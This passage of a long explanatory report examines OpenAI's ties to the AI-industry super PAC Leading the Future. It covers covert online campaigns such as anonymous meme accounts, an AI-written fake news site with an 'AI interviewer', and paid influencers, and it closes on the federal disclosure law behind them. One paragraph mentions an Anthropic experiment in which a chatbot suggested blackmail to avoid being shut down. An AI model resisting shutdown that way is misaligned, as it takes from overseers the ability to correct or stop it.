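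Lehane's part matters more here because politics is his job at OpenAI. WIRED reported that he "helped set up" Leading the Future. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, he was one of several people who advised on creating the super PAC, its party-facing affiliates and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also believe he picked Josh Vlasto to run the group with Zac Moffatt. Transformer asked OpenAI and Leading the Future about this, and neither denied it, though both denied other things in their replies. That doesn't confirm the claim, but they could easily have denied it too.

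Lehane and Vlasto worked together on Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Nathan Calvin of Encode says that Lehane "effectively created" Fairshake while at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and still sits on Coinbase's board.

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, was only part of a strategy that Transformer says people often credit to Lehane. Coinbase, one of Fairshake's largest donors, also created Stand With Crypto, a 501(c)(4) that gave candidates letter grades, organised local chapters and made at least four lobbying visits to the Capitol. The two groups had no formal connection but often worked towards the same goals. Fairshake made politicians afraid to oppose the industry, while Stand With Crypto let the industry point to supporters who weren't billionaires. Build American AI's list of 500,000 names would let the AI industry do the same.

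This resemblance is good evidence of where the design came from, but it doesn't show that Lehane is still involved in the group. Fairshake's methods were public by 2025, and Vlasto knew them first-hand.

Lehane told WIRED that he was "not involved" in day-to-day operations or decisions, and that he had given the group no feedback since its launch. He said he had tried to "let them be their own independent outside thing" and had advised Brockman on political giving only "in a very general way". An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed to Transformer that the people setting up the PAC had consulted Lehane.

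The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, argues that the Journal's reporting seems to contradict OpenAI's June post. Strictly speaking it doesn't, since OpenAI wrote that it "does not direct" the group, in the present tense, and the conversations took place in 2025. Transformer's complaint that OpenAI left Lehane out is fairer. The omission is serious, given that OpenAI used the post to ask other groups to be candid. Someone who read only the post would learn that Brockman had given money, but not that the executive in charge of the company's politics had helped plan the super PAC.

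Another denial is hard to reconcile with Transformer's reporting. The spokeswoman said neither OpenAI nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with Build American AI", but Transformer says Lehane advised on the nonprofit's creation. Perhaps he advised on the network as a whole while the nonprofit was still being planned. Build American AI did not appear in public until October 2025, about two months after the super PAC.

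### Did OpenAI pay for any of it?

The main evidence that OpenAI provided funding is a text message from Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI. On 3 May 2026 he told Transformer that "four separate entities" were funding him for the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Obsolete dates the message to June, when Transformer published it. Transformer later asked how he, Moffatt, Vlasto and Lehane divided the work. He replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, which funds his group.

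Leamer should know who pays for his own organisation, and he had no obvious reason to invent a link that his network denies. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, responded that neither the group nor any affiliated super PAC or nonprofit had ever received money from OpenAI.

Leamer may have used "OpenAI" to mean Brockman, as many people do. The donors named at the launch could easily make up four "entities" if Brockman counts as OpenAI. Leamer also seems to have been imprecise about the money in general. He described Leading the Future as the funder of his group, Build American AI, but Leading the Future's filings suggest that it supplied only a small part of the money the group had by August.

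OpenAI is not among the super PAC's disclosed donors, but no public filing can rule out a gift to Build American AI. The best reason to doubt such a gift is that OpenAI and Leading the Future have both denied it in terms that leave few loopholes. OpenAI is also reportedly considering going public, which would make a false statement about its spending unusually risky. A direct payment from the company looks unlikely, though Leamer has not publicly explained what he meant.

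In WIRED's account, Lehane's position is that OpenAI does not "directly" fund any super PACs. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, draws attention to the word "directly." The obvious indirect route is through Brockman, who presumably owes much of his fortune to the company. But if money that people earned at OpenAI counts as OpenAI's money, the company also funds the other side, since some of its employees gave to the Guardrails Alliance.

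### Does OpenAI direct the group?

Hunt said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. This is compatible with Leamer's remark that the funders have a say, because donors can give their views and leave the decisions to others.

The network's policy positions are more suggestive of a connection. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After some of its employees objected, it dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly afterwards. Leading the Future later endorsed New York's RAISE Act, despite having spent millions against its sponsor, Alex Bores.

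Transformer points out that both moves brought the network closer to OpenAI and further from its largest donor, Andreessen Horowitz. The American Innovators Network, which the venture firm also backs, had opposed both bills. So if a donor was influencing the network that spring, it was more likely someone at OpenAI.

But Build American AI waited to endorse SB 315 until it had passed, when doing so carried no risk, and the network kept funding candidates who opposed strict regulation. It may have been responding to the same public pressure as OpenAI. It also had a reason to please Brockman without being asked, because his second $25m was overdue.

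The two OpenAI executives with the closest ties to the group have both criticised it. Brockman said in May that he did not agree with all of its spending decisions, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Stan. Lehane told the newsletter WP Intelligence that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". People who control an organisation don't usually criticise it to reporters, though they might if it had become an embarrassment. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI instructed the group on the meme accounts or anything else.

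### Could OpenAI's leaders have stopped it?

Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, argued on X that the company's responsibility did not depend on day-to-day control. As he understood it, Leading the Future would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and Lehane could kill it. He asked people to correct him if he was wrong, and Obsolete notes that no one did. Their silence is weak evidence that he was right, especially because OpenAI's staff had good reasons not to discuss Lehane's influence in public.

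In his Slack message around 11 June about having no plans to give more, Brockman also told employees that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). If the ship was Leading the Future, Brockman believed he had some influence over its course. But he may only have meant the trouble the super PAC was causing inside OpenAI.

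The group carried on without Brockman's second $25m. Andreessen Horowitz had already given twice as much as the Brockmans, so he probably couldn't have shut the super PAC down by withholding money. But he did not announce his decision publicly, and it came out only when the New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September. All summer, candidates and other donors could reasonably assume he was still committed.

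A public break in June might have done more, because the super PAC's power depends partly on politicians believing that the AI industry backs it, and OpenAI is the industry's most famous company. Lehane could also have called Vlasto. Lovely asked in Obsolete whether Lehane or Brockman had ever told the group to stop its "dirty tricks", and whether they were really powerless to do so. OpenAI did not respond to the questions. Lehane and Brockman could probably have changed how the group behaved, but it is much less likely that either could have closed it.

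### The argument over "personal capacity"

Teddy Schleifer, who covers political donors for the New York Times, thinks the phrase is useful because it lets a company "have it both ways". The company can say that an executive and his wife acted on their own if a donation causes trouble, but still take the credit if it helps.

Leading the Future benefits from the same ambiguity. It calls itself a coalition of AI companies, which sounds much more impressive if people think of OpenAI rather than Perplexity, the only AI company in its filing for 2025.

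Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that people there see Leading the Future as "the real voice of OpenAI". He said that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what the super PAC wants. Kasten is only one source, but Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, inadvertently supported his account. Jain welcomed the June post because employees could now show it to congressional staff, which suggests that those staff did not already distinguish OpenAI from the super PAC.

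Even people who follow the subject for a living confuse funding from OpenAI with funding from its executives. A Tech Oversight Project newsletter opened by calling Leading the Future "the AI super PAC funded by OpenAI and Palantir", then later attributed the money to executives of those companies. The group's director, Sacha Haworth, argues that OpenAI's political strategist conceived the super PAC and OpenAI's president funded it, so it must be doing what the company wants. Haworth is right, or nearly right, about the super PAC's origins, but people can start an organisation and then lose control of it or lose interest.

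Brockman has made it harder to separate his political donations from OpenAI. According to WIRED, he said in February that they served the company's founding mission. He co-founded OpenAI and helps decide what its mission means in practice, so politicians have more reason to infer what the company wants from his donations than from those of a junior engineer who said the same thing.

OpenAI employees have mostly replied that the company and the super PAC have different goals. Roon, an OpenAI employee with a popular pseudonymous account, wrote that Leading the Future and OpenAI's global affairs team have "entirely opposite views on certain issues". Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, said he knew of no relationship between the company and Bores, the super PAC's first target. He added that he did not expect to persuade his critic that this was "a meaningful distinction".

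Roon's claim became easier to support in September, when Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and said that states should keep legislating until Congress passed them (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He also endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for children and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. Moffatt and Vlasto, by contrast, based their campaign on the danger of a "patchwork" of state laws.

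Both organisations still ultimately want a national standard, though Lehane wants Congress to build on the strictest state laws, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". Around the start of June, Sam Altman met the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, about a draft bill that would override state AI safety laws, according to the Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the bill.

Kasten's point about what Congress hears could hold even if Roon is right about what OpenAI wants, and even if OpenAI and the super PAC disagree completely on policy. If congressional offices think they are hearing from OpenAI, the super PAC can use the company's reputation to argue for things the company opposes.

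In Obsolete, Lovely argues that OpenAI's leaders want to kill regulation by any means and have put layers between the company and the dirty work, mainly to keep employees from feeling responsible. AI researchers are scarce, so losing them would hurt the company. The June post reassured some employees. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy to see it and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC.

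But if the layers were meant to keep the staff quiet, they failed. Other employees don't seem to have been fooled. They challenged Lehane in May and gave money to a rival super PAC in July. Lovely's own later reporting also doesn't fit the theory well. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe the politics behind Brockman's retreat.

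### Since the accounts came to light

OpenAI, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz do not appear to have commented publicly on "Doomers are dumb" or "John Doomer". The Brockmans' representative declined to comment to the Times in September, and Andreessen Horowitz declined to comment to Transformer on its relations with the network. Reporters have put most of their questions to OpenAI, although Andreessen Horowitz gave far more money.

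Brockman's Slack message came about eight days after Lorenz and Johnston published. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had distracted its staff. The timing suggests that the meme accounts may have contributed, but he doesn't mention them in the published parts of the message, and employees had been complaining for weeks. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, which is plausible, though the alliance was part of that pressure.

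Transformer reports that the June admission came specifically from the nonprofit Build American AI, which said one of its own outside vendors was responsible. If the nonprofit also paid the vendor, and if OpenAI is right that the Brockmans never donated to the nonprofit, the couple's money could have reached the vendor only through the super PAC's grants.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the June post for employees, Lovely reports. Kwon is the executive who reportedly followed the meme accounts. He may therefore have been reading the network's work, quite possibly without knowing whose it was, while presenting a statement that OpenAI had no view into the network's operations.

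By the autumn OpenAI was openly supporting more political efforts. Yildirim reports that it was backing two bipartisan bills in Congress that would require AI companies to undergo independent audits. Along with others, it was also backing the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that plans to start work in 2027 and oppose moratoriums on data centres. Build American AI had begun campaigning for data centres in August. OpenAI promised in June to be transparent if its approach to political giving changed. Whether its support for the alliance counts as a change depends on the group's legal form and what OpenAI gives it.

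## Was this an isolated case?

This was not an isolated case. Reporters have connected six other online operations to Leading the Future or its affiliates. The evidence ranges from the network's own documents to a single sentence about some bots. Johnston or Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication, reported four of the six connections. Johnston investigates the AI industry for a living and says that one of the operations targeted him, so the list partly reflects where he and his colleagues have looked.

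### The supporter list

Build American AI, which boasted about its connection to the network, had half a million names on its list of supporters by February 2026. By the start of March, the ads used to build the list had drawn between 10m and 12m views, according to Google and Meta data that Transformer examined. Leading the Future's leaders later told Punchbowl, a Washington newsletter, that the list had close to 1m names.

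If the ads brought in all of the first 500,000 people, about one view in every 20 to 24 produced a sign-up. That would be a surprisingly high rate for online advertising, so some of the sign-ups may have come from elsewhere. Transformer says only that the ads appear to be the main source.

The list is more misleading about what people thought they were joining. One ad read "Congress must act now", and another asked people to support Trump's call for a national standard. Someone who wanted Congress to restrain AI companies could have signed up after seeing either, although the group's template letter asked legislators to remove regulations. Brad Carson of Public First, a direct rival, called the list "vaporware", meaning software that a company announces but never delivers.

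A list of people can be useful even if they never do anything. Transformer cites Stand With Crypto, the crypto industry's supporter group. Reporters who found little sign of a large bloc of crypto voters still had to mention the group's contrary numbers. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future addressed Transformer's questions about the campaign.

### Doomer Daylight

The first anonymous account that Johnston linked to the super PAC was Doomer Daylight. He wrote in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that it had targeted him personally. He said whoever ran it used AI-generated posts to fake grassroots opposition to OpenAI's critics. He was writing about the account by April 2026, about two months before he and Lorenz published their article on the meme accounts.

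Johnston attributes Doomer Daylight to the same "political machine" as the super PAC, and says the account made the same arguments as Chris Lehane, Nathan Leamer, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt. The shared arguments are weak evidence, because plenty of people who like AI and dislike its critics make them without being paid. He had also found that Leading the Future's websites share many legal and technical features with those of other clients of Targeted Victory, the consultancy that Moffatt co-founded. Those features may well show who built the websites, but they don't identify the author of an anonymous account.

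The network does not appear to have replied publicly about Doomer Daylight. The later admission that a vendor for the network ran similar accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", makes Johnston's suspicion more plausible but does not confirm it.

### The Wire by Acutus

In February 2026, PauseAI received an email from a journalist called Michael Chen, who wanted its response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Two months later, Chen wrote to Nathan Calvin of Encode about an AI bill in Tennessee. He gave the article's full title in advance, asked loaded questions and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who could find no journalist of that name connected to Chen's publication, The Wire by Acutus.

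Acutus was an anonymous news site that went online on 29 December 2025. It named no editors or reporters, but its operators described the content as "expert-sourced journalism". By the time Model Republic published Johnston's findings on 24 April, the site had 94 articles. Johnston ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written.

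Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also had evidence from the site's own code. Acutus sent parts of its private editorial software to every visitor's browser, including a button for generating a story draft and a box for background information for the AI to use. Other parts referred to an "AI interviewer", which would explain why Chen never offered to talk on the phone. A Harvard Business School professor had already given Acutus an interview, apparently without realising he was corresponding with software.

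Humans were involved, but not much. An automated reviewer flagged problems in each draft, and someone usually dealt with all of them in under a minute and published the article about ten seconds later. The reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 articles was still that they needed revision.

Only about 15% of the articles were about AI. The others included favourable pieces about drug companies, cryptocurrency, property groups and Republican candidates for the Senate. Johnston thought the mixture looked like a PR firm's client list. One of the AI articles attacked John Sherman, a safety advocate and former broadcaster. Sherman had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. According to the article, Acutus contacted every client listed by his video production firm and asked whether they would go on working with him. Few people may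 have read the piece, but the emails could still have cost Sherman business.

Johnston's search for who was behind the site led him first to Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican PR firm Novus Public Affairs. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written or reposted two of them. Acutus had also quoted him as an expert and published a surprising amount about New Hampshire, where he is based. The main link to Moffatt and the super PAC is that Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client.

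The evidence for Novus's involvement is fairly good. The link to the super PAC is much less certain, because Novus could be working for Targeted Victory on something unrelated to AI. Johnston acknowledged this in the text by writing "If I'm right", but he wrote in the headline that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding" the site. Futurism found the implications striking but described the connections as "not a smoking gun".

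Leading the Future's reply was stronger evidence of a link than anything in the article. In a statement that Obsolete reprinted, the group said it had not known about Acutus and did not use it, but that a vendor apparently had, "without our knowledge", and had since been dismissed. The group did not name the vendor or say what it had done on the site. Many other interests were also represented there, so Leading the Future's network was probably one of several customers rather than the owner.

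PauseAI soon went further than the evidence, writing that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI. Johnston's evidence pointed to Novus as the site's operator. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported that Acutus had published nothing new by August and described its traffic as almost nonexistent. The operators may not have intended the site only for human readers. They had made it easy for AI companies' crawlers to read, which might have put its articles into chatbots' answers.

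### The influencer campaign

In early May, Lorenz reported in WIRED that SM4 was offering influencers up to $5,000 a video for the campaign. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprinted long extracts from the article. An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the client wanted influencers to talk about "why beating China is so important". Build American AI, a lobby group, supplied sample wording that would have the influencer present its script as something she had just found out, including a line that began "I just learned that China is trying really hard".

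Lorenz identified two mothers who posted videos of this kind in early April, one of whom had 412,000 Instagram followers. Both labelled the posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser. The Tech Oversight Project called such posts "undisclosed", which is too strong, because the mothers' followers could tell that someone had paid for them. They could reasonably have guessed that the advertiser was a company selling an AI app.

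A Build American AI briefing document said the campaign had used left-leaning female influencers who post about family life. It now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business figures and men with lifestyle channels. The Tech Oversight Project noted that a Republican operative had answered WIRED's request for comment. Democrats might reasonably have given the videos less weight if they had known that.

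The campaign fits the definition of astroturfing better than the supporter list does, although many people sincerely worry about Chinese AI and advertisers often pay influencers. It is also the best-documented of the six operations, because Lorenz had an invitation to join, an employee's account and the client's own briefing. Other creators confirmed that they had received similar offers, but it is unknown how many accepted. There is no sign that either group denied the campaign was Build American AI's.

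### The "Melanie" profiles

Some time between the Acutus report and early June, Johnston documented fake profiles boosting posts by groups that Leading the Future backs. Obsolete describes them as "pornbots", automated accounts that use sexualised pictures of women to attract attention, and says they were all called Melanie.

This is the weakest of the six cases. That description doesn't indicate who controlled the bots. Someone working for the network could have bought the extra engagement, which is cheap enough that a junior contractor might buy it to improve the monthly figures. But bots also boost strangers' posts to look like real users, and an opponent could buy fake fans for a group to embarrass it. No one seems to have published an estimate of how many bots there were, or a reply from the network.

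### The Urban Legend campaigns

The largest operation came to light after the midterms. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. They did so for more than a year in at least two dozen campaigns, the last of which ended six days before publication. Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, appears to have organised all of the campaigns.

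Model Republic found the campaigns by following influencers' shortened links, which passed through a tracking site before opening the article. The tracking address included a code for the influencer and another for the campaign, and many of the final addresses contained a tag naming Urban Legend as the source of the visit. Under terms it used in 2023, the firm paid influencers for each "conversion", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of these links also invited her followers to become paid influencers through Urban Legend.

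This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but poor evidence of who paid for them. The firm has many clients, some with opposing aims, and most of the roughly 8,000 posts that Model Republic found with this kind of link had nothing to do with AI. Only one post about AI both carried an advertising label and mentioned Build American AI.

The content also suggests that other clients paid for much of the rest. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and Greg Brockman's super PAC had little reason to finance attacks on OpenAI, which he helps to run. Others defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with Build American AI's slogan about beating China. Several campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a separate dark-money group linked to David Sacks. Three of the promoted articles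 even argued for caution about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Other covert campaigns for the industry have no known link to the network. Within about 27 hours in February 2026, five conservative accounts posted seven very similar attacks on a Florida bill to regulate data centres. Johnston, in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, suspected a PR firm called Influenceable but said it was unclear who had paid. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced a much bigger network of pro-Nvidia accounts to an Israeli influence operation. Given these other campaigns, a suspicious pro-AI post is not enough to conclude that Leading the Future was involved.

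### Which cases has the network admitted?

| Operation | Best evidence of a link | Network's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter list | Build American AI's own ads | Promoted the list, but did not address questions about the ads |
| Doomer Daylight | Arguments shared with people in the network | No known reply |
| The Wire by Acutus | Leading the Future's statement | A vendor used it without the group's knowledge |
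| SM4 influencers | Briefing document and agency employee | No known denial |
| "Melanie" profiles | They boosted posts by affiliated groups | No known reply |
| "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer" | Build American AI's statement in June | A vendor ran them, as satire |
| Urban Legend influencers | One post that named Build American AI | No known reply |

The supporter list and the SM4 campaign were the network's own work. It admitted less about Acutus and the meme accounts, blaming a contractor in each case, and did so only after reporters had published their stories.

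Doomer Daylight, the Melanie profiles and nearly all of the Urban Legend material rest on inference, so treating all seven cases as equally certain would give an exaggerated picture of the network. Still, the meme accounts were not a single lapse. In the best-documented cases alone, Build American AI or a vendor was involved in four operations within about six months that misled people about who was speaking or how much support the network had.

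### What did the leaders know?

Campaigns hire contractors for nearly everything, and a network with this much money will have hired many. Some will do things the client would have forbidden. Plagiarism Today points out that the layers of super PACs, PR firms and agencies let the people at the top claim ignorance, and that the claim may sometimes be true. The network could therefore have ended up with two embarrassing vendors because its leaders paid little attention.

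The dates make that excuse weaker for the second vendor. Leading the Future knew by late April that a contractor had been using a fake news site, and considered this serious enough to end the contract. The obvious next step was to ask the other contractors what they were doing. "John Doomer" had posted the rifle picture about a month earlier, and Lorenz and Johnston did not publish until 3 June. Perhaps nobody asked, or someone in charge knew about the accounts and didn't mind, or the vendor concealed them. The leaders would have much of a defence only if the vendor concealed them.

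It is harder to claim ignorance about SM4. Transformer quotes Lorenz's report that the agency "said they reported directly to Vlasto". An agency might exaggerate its access to an important client, but this claim is specific about who supervised the work. If it is accurate, one of the two men who run the super PAC was overseeing an influencer campaign for the supposedly separate nonprofit. That wouldn't show that he also approved the meme accounts, which were far cruder and more likely to cause a scandal.

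The network has also been inconsistent about its leaders' role. When asked about OpenAI's influence, its spokesman said that Moffatt and Vlasto made every decision, though he probably didn't mean individual memes. But the group said it had been unaware of what was going on with Acutus.

These people are also experienced. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* found that Leamer is a former vice president of Targeted Victory. Jill Barclay, named in company filings as Build American AI's president, was a managing director there. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta had hired Targeted Victory, allegedly to run a national campaign to turn the public against TikTok. It is unclear whether Moffatt, Leamer or Barclay was involved. But people who have spent years at such a firm know what can happen when a client pays for online attention without asking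 how the vendor will get it.

### Have supporters of AI regulation done the same?

No one appears to have caught Public First or the main AI safety groups running sockpuppets or inventing journalists. This is some evidence that they haven't, because the industry's allies have money and a strong motive to look. It is not conclusive, because Johnston and Lorenz have done most of the detailed investigation and have concentrated on the industry.

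Safety groups also pay influencers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an eight-week fellowship that required content creators to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Like Build American AI, the British group ControlAI has paid to reach an audience that trusted someone else. It sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that drew 1.8m views, while all the videos on its own channel over 2025 and 2026 had drawn about 8,000 in total.

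These groups have been much more open about it. ControlAI's founder discussed the sponsorships with a reporter, and the Future of Life Institute publishes its budget on the application form. The fellowship set a quota for content on the subject, while Build American AI gave creators sentences to say. But it isn't clear that every creator told viewers where the money came from. Viewers have as much interest in knowing who funded a frightening video about AI as who funded a cheerful one.

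Some of the videos are sensational, too. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then got 10m views. People who saw only the title would have been more alarmed than the main finding justified. But he published the video on his own channel, where critics can hold him responsible.

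Public First has a bigger problem with hidden donors. In spring 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that the nonprofit Public First Action had passed at least $5.5m from anonymous donors to its super PACs. It found no other AI nonprofit doing this at the time. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue but declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to one of its super PACs under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

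He is right that it is common in Washington, but the industry could say the same about most of its own methods. Leading the Future has been the more transparent of the two networks about election money, because it names its super PAC's donors. Its online campaigns are less transparent, because Build American AI almost certainly has undisclosed donors, in Transformer's judgement. Campaign Legal Center describes both Anthropic's donations and those of OpenAI executives as spending by a tiny group of companies and investors with a stake in the rules.

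Transformer mentions another super PAC, DREAM NYC, that was close to Alex Bores's congressional campaign. A government accountability group said the ties raised concerns about illegal coordination, but this is not a finding that any occurred. DREAM NYC is a separate organisation from Public First.

The two networks' election advertising is very similar. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates. Both networks showed some voters ads that sounded favourable to Trump and other voters ads that sounded hostile to him. In Texas, for instance, Public First's Republican committee supported Carlos De La Cruz while its Democratic one supported Colin Allred. None of the four ads Koltai uses to illustrate this pattern mentions AI, and she found that the networks' ads often didn't.

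Voters would struggle to guess from a committee name like Defending Our Values or American Mission that the dispute behind an ad like this is about AI regulation. The two networks differ little here. Both evidently concluded that invoking Trump, as hero or villain, would win more votes than their actual cause. Still, such an ad doesn't lie about the candidate, and it isn't a false flag, since a real committee puts its name to it.

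Leading the Future and its allies complain that secretive "doomer" money is behind much of the opposition to AI. Leamer told the New York Post that a "huge ecosystem" was pushing doomerism without regard for the consequences. The article also cited a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, about donors centred on Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The group said these donors had spent $5.9bn in all, of which $611m had gone to candidates, dark-money groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's coverage "deceptive even for them".

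The larger figure is a poor measure of spending on AI, because Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animals. The smaller one combines research grants with gifts to politicians, so it isn't comparable to a super PAC's budget. Sacks has a different figure. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) gives the size of the plot he alleges as $1bn in its headline. The allegation has some basis, because the movement against AI is not purely a spontaneous one of worried parents. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously.

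Much of that money isn't dark, however. In The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, Schachtel, whose articles Urban Legend's influencers had promoted, accuses the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism of running an influence operation through grants to reporters. His evidence includes the line "This story was supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center" at the end of the funded articles. He is probably right that most readers don't know who the center is or what it wants, but they can look it up, whereas followers of "John Doomer" could not look up who was behind that account.

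## Is it legal to pay for anonymous political accounts?

Paying for anonymous political accounts is usually legal, and it probably was in this case. No federal law stops an advocacy group from paying someone to post under an invented name. The rules requiring groups to identify themselves in their political advertising mostly apply when they buy space for a message, not when they hire someone to write it. Leading the Future's network faces a more serious legal challenge over how its super PACs report their election spending, but a watchdog filed it before anyone had publicly linked the network to the meme accounts.

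### When must an online post say who paid for it?

Federal law requires a "paid for by" disclaimer on certain "public communications". A super PAC must put one on all of its public communications. Under rules the FEC revised in 2022, a nonprofit like Build American AI needs one only if the message asks for campaign contributions or expressly advocates the election or defeat of an identifiable federal candidate.

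Most online posts aren't public communications in this sense. Under *11 CFR 100.26*, an internet message counts only if it is "placed or promoted for a fee" on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. Promotion means paying the platform to make the message more prominent. Opening an ordinary X account and posting memes on it is free. If the vendor posted its memes without paying to promote them, X received no fee, even though the vendor was paid.

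The FEC originally exempted the whole internet. After a federal court ruled that this went too far, the FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) extended the definition to paid advertising on other people's websites. That limit was sensible when most people who wrote about politics online weren't paid, but it fits paid influencers badly. Political Law Briefing reported that the commission invited comments in December 2022 on whether to regulate influencers. The commission changed the definition again in January 2024, but the new wording on promotion covers payments to platforms and doesn't mention payments to authors.

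Someone filing a complaint could still try a few arguments. The definition specifies who must receive the fee for promotion, but not for placement, so perhaps a client that pays a vendor to post on the vendor's own X account has "placed" the message for a fee. X also sells subscriptions that make an account's replies more prominent, which could arguably count as promotion if either account had one. And political committees must put disclaimers on their own websites, a requirement that might be read broadly enough to cover a super PAC's secret X account.

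None of these seems likely to succeed. The vendor doesn't own X, a subscription isn't a payment to promote a particular message, and the nonprofit, not the super PAC, acknowledged the vendor. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center, told The Texas Tribune in 2023 that paying an influencer to discuss a candidate doesn't fit the traditional definitions, "so it's slipping through the cracks".

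### Mocking a candidate, with and without a call to vote

Express advocacy means telling people to vote for or against a candidate. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court gave examples such as "vote for", "elect", "defeat" and "reject". The FEC also counts messages without those words if a reasonable person could only take them as a call to vote for or against a candidate, given the context and how close the election is. Any other message counts as comment on an issue or a person, even if it is obviously meant to hurt a candidate.

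Suppose a vendor makes a meme of an invented congressional candidate, Jane Smith, hiding from her toaster, with the caption "Jane Smith thinks AI is coming for her". The meme identifies a candidate and makes her look silly, but it contains no call to vote against her. A second version adds "Vote against Smith on 3 November".

| Who pays the vendor | Version of the meme | Posted on a free account | Promoted for a fee on X |
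|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Mockery only | No disclaimer | No disclaimer |
| Nonprofit | With the call to vote | No disclaimer, but a report to the FEC if such spending passes $250 in a year | Disclaimer and the same report |
| Super PAC | Mockery only | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
| Super PAC | With the call to vote | No disclaimer, but the super PAC reports it as election spending | Disclaimer, and the super PAC reports it as election spending |

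Even if a post is free to publish, its call to vote normally makes the vendor's fee an "independent expenditure", which is spending on express advocacy that a group doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The FEC exempts unpaid individuals who campaign online from reporting such spending, but a hired vendor is paid. Voters could therefore in theory learn about the payment from a filing, though the post itself would give them no reason to look for one.

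Television has stricter rules. An ad that shows a candidate to the relevant voters within 60 days of a general election, or 30 days of a primary, needs a disclaimer even if it never mentions voting. The toaster meme would therefore need a disclaimer if it aired on TV in late October, but not if it were posted on X.

The posts that reporters have described are well within these legal limits. They called people drones and predicted an apocalypse, but none told anyone how to vote. The Tech Oversight Project mentions personal attacks on lawmakers, and lawmakers who are running again are also candidates. Those attacks might need a disclaimer only if a super PAC paid X to promote them, or if someone else did and they contained express advocacy.

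Federal election law has a narrow rule against impersonation, which bars candidates and their agents from posing as a rival candidate or party in order to damage them. "John Doomer" didn't claim to speak for a candidate or a party. He was an invented member of a loose movement that nobody has a legal right to represent.

### What must the network report about its vendors?

A super PAC must report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. It usually has to name only the company it hired, so that company's subcontractors may never appear in the reports.

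This practice goes back to a 1983 opinion that the FEC gave Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. The commission said the campaign didn't have to list the suppliers its media consultant used, because the consultant was a separate business, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The arrangement means a campaign doesn't have to itemise every camera operator and printing firm its agency hires.

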